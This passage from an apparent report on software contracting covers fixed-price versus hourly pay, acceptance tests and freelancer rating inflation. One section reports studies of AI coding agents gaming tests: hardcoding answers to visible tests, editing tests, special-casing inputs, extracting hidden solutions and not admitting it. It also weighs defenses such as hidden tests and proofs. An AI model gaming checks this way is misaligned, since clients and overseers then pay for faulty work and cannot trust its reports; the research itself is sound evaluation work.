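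It is less clear whether reputable firms had smaller overruns. In the results that Olken reproduces, reputation has some statistically significant links with the form of contract and with the share of the overrun that the firm paid, but none of the twelve estimates for the size of the overrun is marked as significant. Two of those estimates are much larger than the rest, so there may still be a difference.

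The study is therefore better evidence about who pays for overruns than about who causes them. Similar overruns wouldn't prove that all the firms were equally careful, because less reputable firms more often had to pay for their own overruns and so had a stronger reason to avoid them. That incentive could have hidden a difference in how the firms would have behaved if the client had been paying.

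Reputable firms may also get time-and-materials contracts because of the work they do. Rathinam found that they tend to receive more complicated and uncertain projects, which suit such contracts regardless of the firm. Banerjee and Duflo tried to rule this out by controlling for the type of project, and some of their estimates compare projects by the same firm. But firms averaged fewer than two projects each, so few such comparisons were possible.

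### Which projects get which contract

Rathinam's own sample was small, with 48 contracts from companies in a technology park in Thiruvananthapuram, India. About 30 percent were for transcribing business and medical records, so the study is only partly about software. Fixed-price contracts were more common overall, but the most complex and uncertain projects tended to have time-and-materials contracts, as Bajari and Tadelis would expect.

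The companies revised the contracted cost or hours in more than half of the projects, by an average of about 5 percent of total spending, and none reported a dispute. Writing proposals, specifications and contracts took an average of 12 percent of all hours, which is a substantial transaction cost for contracts of five or six pages.

Gopal, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2003), in *Contracts in Offshore Software Development*, studied the records of 93 projects from a single leading Indian contractor. Of these, 55 had a fixed price and 38 were on time and materials, as clarified in a later erratum. Uncertainty about requirements, team size and resource shortages helped explain which type of contract a project had, and the type of contract helped explain the contractor's profit.

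*On Vendor Preferences for Contract Types in Offshore Software Projects* summarizes earlier research showing that offshore contractors earn more, on average, under time-and-materials contracts than under fixed-price ones. This is surprising if a fixed price includes a payment for risk. Contractors may underestimate difficult fixed-price jobs and have to absorb the loss, or time-and-materials projects may differ in ways that would make them profitable under any contract.

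Comparing averages can't separate these explanations. *On Vendor Preferences* uses endogenous switching regression, which models the choice of contract together with the profit under each type. It estimates what a project would have earned under the other contract. Nobody observed the same project under both contracts, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the method models the choice.

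### Quality under a fixed price

Gopal's later work, *The role of contracts on quality and returns to quality*, argues that software quality is higher under a fixed price, even though the contractor keeps whatever it saves by skipping tests. It reports strong support for this claim from 100 projects completed by a leading Indian contractor.

The proposed explanation is that a fixed price gives the contractor a reason to work efficiently, partly by avoiding mistakes. It must correct them at its own expense, much as Safelite's installers had to redo faulty windshields, whereas under time and materials it can bill the client for the corrections. The study also argues that contractors assign their better-trained people to fixed-price projects, where they have the most to lose, and that higher quality raises their profit margins only on those projects.

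If staffing is the main reason, clients can't all gain by switching to fixed prices. A contractor has a limited number of good programmers, and assigning them to a fixed-price project takes them away from clients who pay by the hour. Some of the fixed-price client's gain would therefore be a loss for those clients.

The result also conflicts with the German bank's experience. The bank was satisfied with the quality of only one project, the one with a time-and-materials contract. One of its fixed-price contractors replaced experienced staff with less experienced people. A contractor facing a loss can save money by preventing mistakes or by using cheaper staff. It is more likely to choose cheaper staff if the client won't notice the difference before accepting the work.

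Both findings could also reflect the kind of project. Suppose simple projects have 2 faults per thousand lines of code and complex ones have 8, whatever the contract. Suppose also that clients buy 80 of 100 simple projects at a fixed price, but only 20 of 100 complex ones.

| | Simple projects | Complex projects | Average faults per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | 80 | 20 | 3.2 |
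| Time and materials | 20 | 80 | 6.8 |

The fixed-price projects have fewer than half as many faults, even though the contract made no difference. Researchers can correct for this by comparing projects of similar complexity, but only if the records measure complexity well. A manager who suspects that a project will be troublesome may refuse to quote a fixed price for it, and the records won't include her suspicion. This problem didn't arise with the tree planters in British Columbia, because their fixed-wage days were chosen at random.

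Gopal's later studies also include only completed projects. They therefore leave out any fixed-price job that a contractor abandoned because it was losing money, which would be a serious failure for the client.

### Paying strangers by the hour

In the Indian studies, clients had to trust a contractor before they would pay for its time. An online marketplace made hourly payment acceptable in another way. *An Empirical Study of Online Software Outsourcing* (Lin, Viswanathan and Agarwal, 2010) covers a site where clients mostly bought small jobs for $150 to $300. Until September 2009, every job had a fixed price. The client paid the money into an account held by the site, which released it to the programmer once the client accepted the work.

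The site then introduced hourly contracts, along with software that monitored the programmer by taking screenshots, webcam pictures and random samples of keystrokes. If the client thought a programmer had inflated the hours, the site's staff could use these recordings to settle the dispute. Monitoring thus let the client prove how much effort the programmer had made, which would otherwise have been hidden. The client could also end the contract at any time.

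Lin and colleagues compared bids for hourly jobs in the first year with bids for fixed-price jobs in the three months before the change. They left out clients and programmers who had already worked together. Having no ratings from earlier clients reduced a programmer's odds of winning by over 58 percent under a fixed price and by about 30 percent under hourly pay. A programmer who would otherwise have a 10 percent chance of winning would have a chance of about 4.5 percent at a fixed price and 7.2 percent by the hour.

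Their explanation is that clients can risk hiring an unknown programmer if they can watch the work and stop paying. With a fixed-price job, a client may not discover that it chose badly until the deadline, when it can still refuse to release the money but has already lost the time.

The evidence that contract type matters is stronger for the effect of having no ratings than for the effect of having better ones. When Lin and colleagues analyzed all the bids together, the effect of having no ratings differed between fixed-price and hourly contracts by a statistically significant amount. A higher average rating helped significantly under a fixed price but not under hourly pay. However, those two estimates were fairly close, and the hourly one came from a much smaller sample.

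Clients also chose whether to use the new contract, and those who tried it first may have been more willing to risk hiring a newcomer. *Effectiveness of Reputation in Contracting for Customized Production*, a later study of a major online labor market, matched similar contracts and followed the same contractors over time. It again found that reputation mattered for output-based contracts but had no significant effect for contracts that pay for inputs such as hours.

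These results seem to contradict Banerjee and Duflo, who link time-and-materials contracts with good reputations. Monitoring probably explains the difference. A client that has screenshots and the right to stop the work needs to trust a contractor less than one that can't see how the hours are spent. But screenshots show that a programmer is working, not that the code is right. The online shop could have watched all the work on its discount codes without noticing that nobody had thought about returns.

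### Certificates as a measure of process

A client that can't judge a contractor's software may be able to find out how the contractor works. Outside assessors certify software firms under schemes such as ISO 9001 and the capability maturity model, which examine a firm's procedures and not the program a client is buying. The firm pays for the assessment once and can show the result to every client, so clients don't each have to inspect its procedures.

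Rathinam treats certification as a sign of reputation, as Banerjee and Duflo did and as Ashish Arora and Jai Asundi did in their 1999 work on the Indian industry. He argues that a certificate helps with adverse selection because it shows that a firm can do good work. It doesn't show that the firm will take care on the next job, so clients judge that by the firm's age and their past dealings with it. Only a third of the firms in his sample had a certificate.

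Clients may learn something about a firm from its certificate even if earning it did not change how the firm works. *Certification in the Indian Offshore IT Services Industry*, which covers 1997 to 2002, found that more cost-effective firms and exporters were more likely to seek certification. If certified firms do well afterwards, it may only be because they were better to begin with. This matters much more to a contractor deciding whether certification will improve its work than to a client choosing among contractors.

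A certificate identifies good contractors only if bad ones find it too expensive to get. On the marketplace that Lin and colleagues studied, programmers could take an online exam for about $50 and retake it a few days later if they failed. Anyone who passed an exam in any subject had an "Expert" icon next to their bids. If every attempt costs $50, a programmer who passes half the time spends $100 on average, and one who passes a fifth of the time spends $250. Both programmers will buy the icon if it adds more than $250 to their profit, and clients then can't use it to tell the two apart.

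Lin and colleagues found that the icon did not significantly affect the chance of winning a job under either type of contract. Their estimate for fixed-price jobs was too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction.

### Choosing between a fixed price and hourly pay

The usual advice is still to pay a fixed price for work the client can fully specify, and to pay by the hour for work it expects to revise. But hourly pay requires paperwork. In *Inter-Firm Contracts*, a survey of research on contracts between companies, Lafontaine and Slade (2010) point out that contracts covering the contractor's costs are more expensive to administer because the contractor must document its expenses. Someone at the client must also read those documents and judge whether the hours were reasonable.

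The choice of contract may depend less on the project when the client and contractor have a long relationship. Shi and Susarla (2009) argue in *Choosing Procurement Contracts To Facilitate Self-Enforcement* that complexity matters less to this choice when the parties also rely on informal promises that they expect each other to keep. If they trust each other, they can agree on a fixed price for a complicated job and deal fairly with the changes.

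A client with unclear requirements and no trusted contractor is in the weakest position. It can pay for a few hours of work and stop if the result is poor. It can also pay by the hour until the requirements are clear and then agree on a fixed price for the rest, though by then the contractor knows more about the job than any competitor.

Some of these protections would also work with an AI agent. Stopping after a poor first result limits the client's loss even if the supplier doesn't care about losing the job, as long as the client can recognize a poor result. A fixed price can still make the provider pay for wasted computing, but it doesn't fill the gaps in an unclear order. An AI agent gains nothing from being idle, so a client reading its activity log should look for mistaken assumptions rather than idleness.

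## Evidence on specifications, modules and acceptance tests

Companies that buy software have tried to write clearer orders and make the results easier to check. They divide a program into parts, write down what each part must do, and agree on acceptance tests that the work must pass before the client accepts it. Writing all this adds to the client's extra costs, so it pays off only if it saves more on supervision and repairs.

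### Dividing a program at narrow interfaces

In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) compared two ways of dividing a small indexing program into modules. The program takes lines of text, repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end, and lists all the versions in alphabetical order. The line "red wine sauce" also appears as "wine sauce red" and "sauce red wine", so a reader can find it under any of its words.

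Most programmers would make each step a separate part, or module: one to read the lines, one to shift the words, one to sort and one to print. Every module then works directly on the stored text and depends on how it is arranged in the computer's memory. In Parnas's alternative, one module stores the text, and the others call it to get a particular character of a particular word. If the programmers later change how they store the text, they must alter every module in the first design but only one in the second.

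Parnas called his principle information hiding. Each module hides one design decision from the rest. Its interface, which is what other programmers must know to use it, reveals as little as possible. A narrow interface also suits a contract, because the client can describe it briefly and separate teams can start work without first designing complicated shared formats.

A specification can also be too detailed. Parnas admitted that he had fixed the order in which the shifting module listed its results, which needlessly ruled out some good designs. His case rests on reasoning about examples and on class projects. The index program was small enough for a good programmer to write in a week or two, and evidence on larger systems came later.

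### One module from specification to payment

The online shop could order its refund calculation as a separate module. The interface is a single command that takes an order and the returned items and outputs the refund amount. Under the specification, the refund for an item is what the customer paid for it after discounts, refunds on an order never exceed the total paid, and nobody can return an item twice. The shop and the contractor then agree on four tests.

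| Test | Required result |
|---|---|
| Items at $60 and $40 with 10 percent off; the customer returns the $40 item | $36 |
| Same order; the customer returns both items | $90 in total |
| Three items at $10 with $10 off the order; the customer returns them one at a time | $6.67, $6.67 and $6.66 |
| The customer returns the same item twice | No second refund |

The first test would have caught the shop's original fault. The third covers a case the shop might not have thought of. Each item cost a third of $20, so rounding each refund to the nearest cent would pay out $20.01 in total. Writing the test forces someone to decide who loses the extra cent, so the contractor doesn't have to guess.

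The contract sets a price of $400. The shop runs the tests on its own computer within five days of delivery and pays if the module passes all four. If the module fails any of them, the contractor corrects it without extra pay and delivers it again. A fault that both sides could see but neither could prove in court now shows up as a failed test with a numerical result.

Suppose a customer paid the $90 with a $50 gift card and $40 from a bank card. She returns both items, and the refund module correctly calculates a refund of $90. The payment module sends all refunds to the customer's bank card, as its specification requires. She has turned $50 of store credit into cash, although both modules passed their tests and neither contractor broke a contract.

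The shop can catch this only by testing the modules together, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten features form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Nobody tests every pair, so a client must judge which features are likely to affect each other.

### Whether modules replace supervision

Dividing work into modules seems to reduce a client's need to supervise how its contractors work, but not its need to check what they deliver. Tiwana (2008), in *Does technological modularity substitute for control?*, tested this on 120 software outsourcing alliances. Modular design, control over the contractor's methods and control over its results were each associated with better performance. In more modular projects, control over methods mattered less, but control over results mattered just as much.

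Modular designs may also reduce how much the client has to explain. Tiwana (2008), in *Does interfirm modularity complement ignorance?*, studied 209 alliances between American firms and software companies in Russia, Ireland and India, and found that modularity lowered the need to share knowledge. The programmers of the German bank's web portal likewise didn't have to know how the bank calculated the data on the screen. However, neither study assigned modular designs at random, and a client that understands its own system well can probably both divide it into modules and manage a contractor well.

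*The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) reviewed 142 studies of the idea that people whose parts of a system depend on each other will also have organizational ties, such as regular contact or a shared employer. Of 50 studies that described how firms organize work, 70 percent strongly supported the hypothesis, 22 percent partly supported it and 8 percent did not support it. In 13 of the 17 studies of buyers and suppliers, companies tended to buy the modular components from outside.

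Another 64 studies in the review looked at performance. Ten of them described organizations that did badly because they had divided the work before they knew how the parts affected each other. Ford, for example, moved quickly to have suppliers design and test whole modules of its cars, and failed. Hyundai went more slowly and appeared to be succeeding. In 20 studies, companies kept up their knowledge of parts they did not make, and all of these companies performed well. Colfer and Baldwin caution that researchers like to study successful firms, so companies that tried this and failed may be missing from the studies.

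Open-source software was the main exception. Ten of 18 descriptive studies found that people worked on closely connected code without the expected ties to one another, and Colfer and Baldwin say digital tools made this possible. AI agents can also work from a shared copy of the code, so they may be able to coordinate without dividing it into separate modules. The client still needs separate modules if it wants to check one part at a time.

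### A payroll system accepted too early

In March 2010 the health service of Queensland, Australia, began paying its staff with a new system from IBM. Newman (2013), the state's premier during the later inquiry, told parliament that the contract price was supposed to be A$6.194 million. iTnews' *QLD Govt contributed to payroll project 'death spiral'* reports that the system produced more than 35,000 payroll anomalies, and it puts the eventual cost to taxpayers at A$1.25 billion. Much of that cost is for years of repairing and running the system.

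The trouble began with the specification. The Register's *IBM committed 'ethical transgressions' to win botched project* (2013) quotes the inquiry's finding that the state did not adequately explain its many complicated pay rules and that IBM did not actively ask about them. The two sides then disputed what the contract covered. iTnews' *QLD Health payroll will never be automated* reports that an IBM witness blamed the state's constant changes, saying each one forced the company to redesign, rebuild and retest.

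The project had acceptance tests, but David Mansfield, an expert appointed by the inquiry, wrote that the state had pushed an immature system through unsatisfactory testing to meet a deadline. An acceptance test protects a client only if the client is prepared to refuse delivery, and a client in a hurry may prefer the risk of faults to another delay.

The state also could not recover anything afterwards, the inquiry found. In September 2010 it had released IBM from all claims and paid the money it had withheld, in return for repairs to about 35 defects, as Technology Decisions' *Queensland Government bans IBM from future contracts* reports. One case can't show how often acceptance fails, but this failure did not depend on the contractor hiding its work, because people knew the system was not ready when they switched it on.

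### Code that passes tests but nobody would adopt

AI coding agents usually work with automated tests, so it matters how much we can infer about their code from a passed test. Some of the best evidence is in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) by METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, each with tests that a correct solution should pass.

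Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI models, without knowing who had written each one. Maintainers are the people who decide which changes a project adopts. The models were GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, from 3.5 Sonnet to 4.5 Sonnet. The tests had been passed by 265 of the changes, but the maintainers would have adopted only about a third to a half of those.

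Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already adopted. They approved 68 percent. After adjusting for this, METR still concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some did not solve the problem or broke other code, while others were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Verbosity and ignored conventions will bother a client that must maintain the program for years, but perhaps not one that never intends to modify it.

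The AI models had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review, so the result does not show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model tested dates from 2025, and later models may do better. METR ran a similar comparison in 2025 with one model and 18 much larger tasks, but its own staff reviewed the code. The 2026 study is more convincing because its reviewers were real maintainers who could not see who had written the code.

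Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, were broken. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so correct solutions failed. Others checked too little and let incomplete solutions pass. A client that used such tests to decide payment would refuse to pay for some good work and pay for some bad work.

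### Parts that pass alone and fail together

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents build systems whose parts work together. Its 30 tasks ranged from a small program that reads data files to a complete operating system kernel. The agents could see and run tests of single features, but not the hidden tests, which combined those features in ways the specification already required. For a database, the visible tests checked separately whether the program could join two tables and group the results, and a hidden test required both at once.

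Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests, depending on how the researchers organized its repeated attempts. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, because its grouping code could not recognize columns that its joining code had produced.

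The worst gaps grew with the size of the job. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program length. Length explained only a modest part of the variation, so a client can't use it to predict the quality of a particular job.

The most striking case was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, used an existing compiler to get the correct answers to the visible tests and stored them in a 2,900-line table. The resulting program passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

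Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking by the whole gap, which is too broad. They found on inspection that deliberate exploits were rare and that most failures came from parts that did not fit together. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how models learn reward hacking, warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones does not prove it. The remedy depends on what caused the gap. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests of combined features, the database's gap fell from 35 points to 9, but the compiler's rose by 25, which suggests that the agent could not do the harder job.

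### Tests that contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) isolated gaming by changing the tests so that no honest solution could pass. For instance, if the specification implied an answer of 2, the altered test might require 3. The benchmark included two altered versions of each task, covering 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 shorter programming problems. The instructions told the models to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong.

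On the SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer, GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the time. When a second test contradicted the first, GPT-5 passed 54 percent of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50 percent and OpenAI's o3 49 percent. On the shorter problems with one altered answer, GPT-5 passed only 2.9 percent of the time. To pass, some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognized a particular test or returned a different output when called again with the same input.

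These rates do not measure how often coding agents cheat on ordinary jobs, where an honest solution is usually possible. They also depended heavily on the instructions. On the shorter problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under loose instructions and 1 percent under the strictest. On the SWE-bench tasks, letting models stop and ask for human help lowered GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, but lowered Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. A client can easily offer that option, though someone must answer the requests.

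Newer models still have this problem. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants loopholes in 89 coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR was trying to estimate how long a task the model could complete, measured in hours of human work. Its estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how it treated the cheating, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR considered none of them robust.

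Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check either. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some models may have misunderstood what the rules allowed.

### How gaming changes what a pass means

Suppose 10 percent of deliveries are faulty, and the acceptance tests catch 80 percent of the faulty ones and reject no good work. Then suppose the supplier shapes its work to pass those tests, and the tests now catch only 20 percent of faulty deliveries.

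| Out of 1,000 deliveries | Tests catch 80% | Tests catch 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 100 | 100 |
| Rejected | 80 | 20 |
| Accepted | 920 | 980 |
| Faulty but accepted | 20 | 80 |
| Share of accepted work that is faulty | 2.2% | 8.2% |

The client accepts four times as many faulty deliveries but sees only that the rejection rate has fallen from 8 percent to 2 percent, so it could easily conclude that the supplier has improved.

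At the shop's earlier figures, a fault costs $1,500 if the shop accepts it and $100 to repair if a test catches it, so each missed fault adds $1,400. The 60 additional faults that the tests miss therefore cost $84,000, or $84 for each of the 1,000 deliveries. The shop should be willing to pay up to $84 per delivery to make its tests as effective as before. The calculation is the same whether a contractor cut corners to get paid or a search procedure kept the version with the best score.

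### Hidden tests, independent testers and proofs

One defense is to publish the specification but keep some tests secret. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero, but it also lowered the models' scores on ordinary, solvable tasks. Letting models read the tests but not change them preserved performance on those tasks and stopped models from editing the tests, but not from writing code to fit them.

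The main cost is writing the hidden tests. Zhao and colleagues needed 2,783 of them, or about 93 per task, in addition to 1,779 visible tests. A run cost them about $3 on average with Claude Code and $51 with Codex, less than a programmer would charge to write 93 tests. The client can spread the cost by reusing the tests, but each time it explains why a delivery failed, it reveals something about them. The client must also keep the tests out of the agent's reach, since GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden solutions during METR's evaluation.

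The client can also have someone other than the supplier write the tests from the specification. An independent tester won't repeat the supplier's misreading of the order, but the client has to pay a second person to understand it. Careful review takes a lot of work. OpenAI had five engineers examine each of the 286 tasks flagged in its first screening, a total of 1,430 reviews. An AI model costs less, but the models that Zhong and colleagues used as monitors caught only 42 to 65 percent of the cheating on the larger tasks.

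Independent tests can also all miss the same kind of error. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line compiler under human supervision, and the compiler passed an established suite of more than 900 test programs. When Zhao and colleagues ran their own tests on the compiler, it passed 97.8 percent of the simple ones and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones. It handled valid programs well but failed to reject many invalid ones. The established suite did not test for this because all its programs were valid.

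A machine-checked proof can cover every case. For the refund module, a programmer or an AI agent could prove that no sequence of returns pays back more than the customer spent. The supplier's motives don't matter if the client controls the proof checker and the statement to prove. The client must pay people to write and check the formal statement, and the supplier must produce the proof, which may take far more work than the four tests.

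But a module that always refunds nothing would satisfy that statement. The shop must also require that each refund equal the price paid, and say how to round it. Even if all this were proved, the gift card fault would remain, because the statement covers how much the shop refunds but not where the money goes.

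## Platform data on ratings of freelancers

An acceptance test covers one delivery, but a client choosing among strangers also wants to know how they did on earlier jobs. The Indian software firms in Banerjee and Duflo's study could point to their age and their past dealings with a client. On an online labor market, where clients hire freelancers for remote work, the client and freelancer have usually never met. Tadelis's *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms* contrasts such platforms with a store, where buyers can handle the goods before buying. Platforms try to provide the missing information by asking clients to rate each finished job and showing the ratings to later clients.

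### Five stars for almost everyone

*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studies freelancer ratings on one large online labor market. When a contract ends, the client scores the freelancer from 1 to 5 on six aspects of the job, and the platform combines the scores into a single rating. Each side has 14 days to rate the other. Neither sees the other's rating before giving its own, so a freelancer can't retaliate for a bad rating by giving one. About 82 percent of clients leave feedback.

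The average rating rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and almost half of that rise came in the first year. The share of contracts with a perfect rating rose from 33 to 85 percent. Filippas and colleagues describe this as a change over six years, but their chart covers more than nine. Ratings also rose in the four other marketplaces they had data for, including another labor market and a home-sharing site.

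Ratings may have risen because clients were more satisfied, since the platform may have attracted better freelancers or become better at matching them with jobs. But clients may also have lowered their standards, which would raise ratings without a matching rise in satisfaction. This is an example of reputation inflation. The same increase appears among both first-time and experienced clients and freelancers, so a change in how experienced users are can't explain it. Separating inflation from the other causes required a second measure of satisfaction that clients had less reason to inflate.

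### What clients admitted in private

The platform began asking clients privately whether they would hire the freelancer again for a similar project. It promised not to show the answers to freelancers or other clients. The same clients also gave the usual public rating.

| Private answer: hire again? | Share of clients | Of these, share who publicly gave more than 4.75 stars |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely yes | 65.7% | 95.7% |
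| Probably yes | 19.4% | 71.3% |
| Probably not | 8.3% | 34.3% |
| Definitely not | 6.6% | 15.7% |

About 15 percent of clients were privately dissatisfied, but fewer than 4 percent publicly gave three stars or less. Of the clients who would definitely not rehire the freelancer, 28.4 percent gave four stars or more. (Slides by Filippas and colleagues put this at 24 percent, which matches the share who gave more than four stars.) Clients almost never publicly criticized a freelancer they had praised in private.

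The public ratings still carried some information. The figures in the table imply that about 5 percent of clients who gave more than 4.75 stars were privately dissatisfied, compared with 57 percent of those who gave less. A lower rating was therefore a fairly reliable warning, but about a quarter of dissatisfied clients still gave a top rating, which made it less reliable as reassurance.

This comparison shows that clients were kinder in public, but they might always have been. Evidence that standards fell comes from the nine months after June 2014, when the platform privately asked clients how likely they were to recommend the freelancer, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average private score fell while the average public rating for the same jobs rose slightly. Relative to their starting points, the two ended 3.5 percentage points apart. Nine months is a short period, but growing satisfaction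 is unlikely to have caused both trends.

### An estimate from written comments

Clients had written comments throughout the platform's history, so the researchers used them to study the longer period. They trained a statistical model to predict star ratings from the words in comments, using a short window early in the data, and then applied it to later comments. If clients had kept the same standards, the predicted and actual ratings should have risen together.

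Actual ratings rose from 3.96 to 4.86 over the comparison period, but predicted ratings reached only 4.25. That leaves 0.61 of the 0.90 rise unexplained, so Filippas and colleagues attribute 67.7 percent of the increase to inflation. They also compared the ratings clients gave when using identical phrases. Clients who called the work "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

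They argue that the true share is probably higher, because written praise can become inflated too. But the method could also overestimate the share. Clients write "good job" whether the work pleased them a little or a lot. If freelancers improved, clients who wrote those words would typically be more satisfied than before, and the model would count that improvement as inflation. Improvement is unlikely to explain the whole result, though, because private scores, which don't depend on the model, declined.

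The estimate has changed between versions of the study. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017) attributed at least 35 to 45 percent of the rise to lower standards, and the 2019 and 2020 versions raised this to more than half. The journal version (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) summarizes the result more cautiously, attributing "much of" the rise to inflation and discussing its "likely causes", where the 2020 version claimed to identify the root cause. All four versions report substantial inflation, and "more than half" is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but the figure of 67.7 percent depends heavily on the method.

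### Why raters lower their standards

A bad rating harms the freelancer and, indirectly, the client who gave it, because the freelancer may complain or refuse to help later, or the client may feel guilty. In surveys run by the platform that Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) describe, some clients said they feared retaliation and others said they didn't want to hurt anyone.

This explains why ratings are generous, but not why they keep rising. Filippas and colleagues argue that they rise because the meaning of each rating changes as other clients become more generous. When clients give five stars only for excellent work, four stars mean good work. Once they give five stars for good work too, a four-star rating suggests that something went wrong. Because four stars now do a freelancer more harm, a mildly disappointed client gives five instead, which makes four-star ratings rarer and more damaging.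 On Uber, an average of 4.6 stars has been low enough to put a driver at risk of removal.

The researchers' model has only two ratings, good and bad. A client who receives bad work gains b from rating it truthfully but loses c × D, where D is how much a bad rating lowers the freelancer's next wage and c is the share of that loss the client feels. She falsely rates the work good if c × D is at least b.

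Suppose half of all freelancers succeed in 80 percent of jobs and the other half in 20 percent, and a successful job is worth $100. If all clients are truthful, a freelancer with a good rating can expect a wage of $68 and one with a bad rating $32, so a bad rating costs $36. If nearly all clients lie by giving good ratings after failed jobs, a good rating is almost uninformative, and freelancers who have one earn about $50. A bad rating still leads to a wage of $32, because nobody gives one falsely, so it now costs the freelancer only about $18.

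In this model, the penalty for a bad rating therefore shrinks as more clients lie, whereas the verbal argument requires it to grow. Ratings still rise, but only because clients start out mostly truthful and take time to adjust. Mild criticism can become more damaging only on a scale with at least three levels, where the meaning of the middle rating can change. That is plausible for a five-star scale, but the two-rating model doesn't show it.

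### When the private scores became public

In March 2015, the platform announced that it would use the private scores to calculate an average for each freelancer's public profile. It updated the average only after five new scores, so freelancers usually couldn't tell which client had given which score. If clients had worried only about angering freelancers, they would have had little reason to change the scores they gave.

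The scores began rising immediately, while the satisfaction that the researchers predicted from written comments changed little, so the gap between the two widened by about 0.13 points on a ten-point scale. Filippas and colleagues prefer an estimate that compares each client's scores before and after the change. In that estimate, the gap jumped by 0.07 points and then grew by about 0.01 points a month. They conclude that reluctance to harm freelancers is enough to inflate scores, even when nobody can retaliate.

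The change applied to everyone at once, so the result depends on using the written comments as a benchmark. Filippas and colleagues also acknowledge that freelancers may have told clients that the scores now mattered and pressed them for better ones. The effect was also small. The 2019 version projected that the average would reach the maximum in about seven years if the trend continued, but the paper's model predicts that inflation slows over time.

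Clients are most candid when their ratings have no consequences, but those ratings don't help the next client. A platform can force raters to be selective, as the US Army does by letting senior officers give the top rating, "most qualified", to no more than half of the people they rate. Such a limit is hard to apply in a labor market, where a client may hire only one freelancer a year.

Changing the words on the scale may be more practical. In a randomized experiment, a large online labor market added a question to its feedback form and varied the wording and possible answers. Some versions replaced numbers with mostly positive phrases, so a client could choose a milder compliment without seeming to complain. Ratings on these scales were much less inflated and more informative about freelancers' quality. This is strong evidence that wording matters, but ratings on the new scales could also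 inflate once clients learned how each phrase affected a freelancer's chances of getting work.

### What a first rating is worth

Even when ratings are inflated, freelancers who have them have an advantage over those who don't. On the software marketplace that Lin and colleagues studied, programmers with no ratings had less than half the odds of winning a fixed-price job that rated programmers had. Newcomers may also differ from established freelancers in other ways, so researchers need to assign first jobs at random to measure the effect of a rating.

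*Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (Pallais, 2014) reports an experiment on the labor market oDesk. Pallais invited freelancers to apply for ten-hour data-entry jobs and hired 952 applicants at random. According to her trial registration, the experiment included 3,767 applicants, all of whom had asked for $3 an hour or less. Some of those she hired got an ordinary public rating, while others got a more detailed evaluation. The applicants she didn't hire served as the comparison group.

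Over the next two months, newcomers who got one of these jobs earned roughly three times as much as they would have otherwise. A detailed evaluation helped freelancers more than an ordinary rating did. Both groups had done the same work, so the extra benefit must have come from the information, not from practice. But research-ethics rules prevented Pallais from publishing detailed evaluations of anyone she rated below four stars, about 17 percent of those hired. The experiment therefore doesn't show how detailed criticism would affect a freelancer.

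Pallais argues that clients hire too few newcomers because the first client to take the risk pays for information that other clients then use for free. A newcomer could compensate the first client by charging less, much as Olken's contractors might do the first order for nothing, but few seem to do so. In one set of 2,332 applications for data-entry jobs, only 17 percent of inexperienced applicants bid below the client's budget.

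The provider of a new AI agent can solve this problem more easily than a freelancer earning $3 an hour, who has to give up her own time to prove herself. An extra job costs the provider little, so it can offer free trials, and what clients learn from them applies to every copy of the same system.

### Who or what carries an AI agent's reputation

A freelancer's rating is useful because the person who did the earlier jobs will also do the next one. With an AI agent, it is less clear whose past work should count. Suppose the online shop subscribes to an AI agent from a small company that built it on a large AI developer's model. The shop could look at four records.

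The provider's brand covers everything the small company sells and can last for years. The model version is the particular trained system underneath, which many other products may share. The configured agent is that model together with the provider's instructions, tools and limits on what it may do. The agent's record with this one shop includes whether it has learned from the shop's files that discounts affect refunds.

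An agent with a good record at other shops may not suit this shop's accounts, and the same model can do well with one set of tools and badly with another. Clients often have more information about the model than about the configured agent that does the work. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four of 30 leading AI agents had formal, published safety and evaluation documents about the agent itself.

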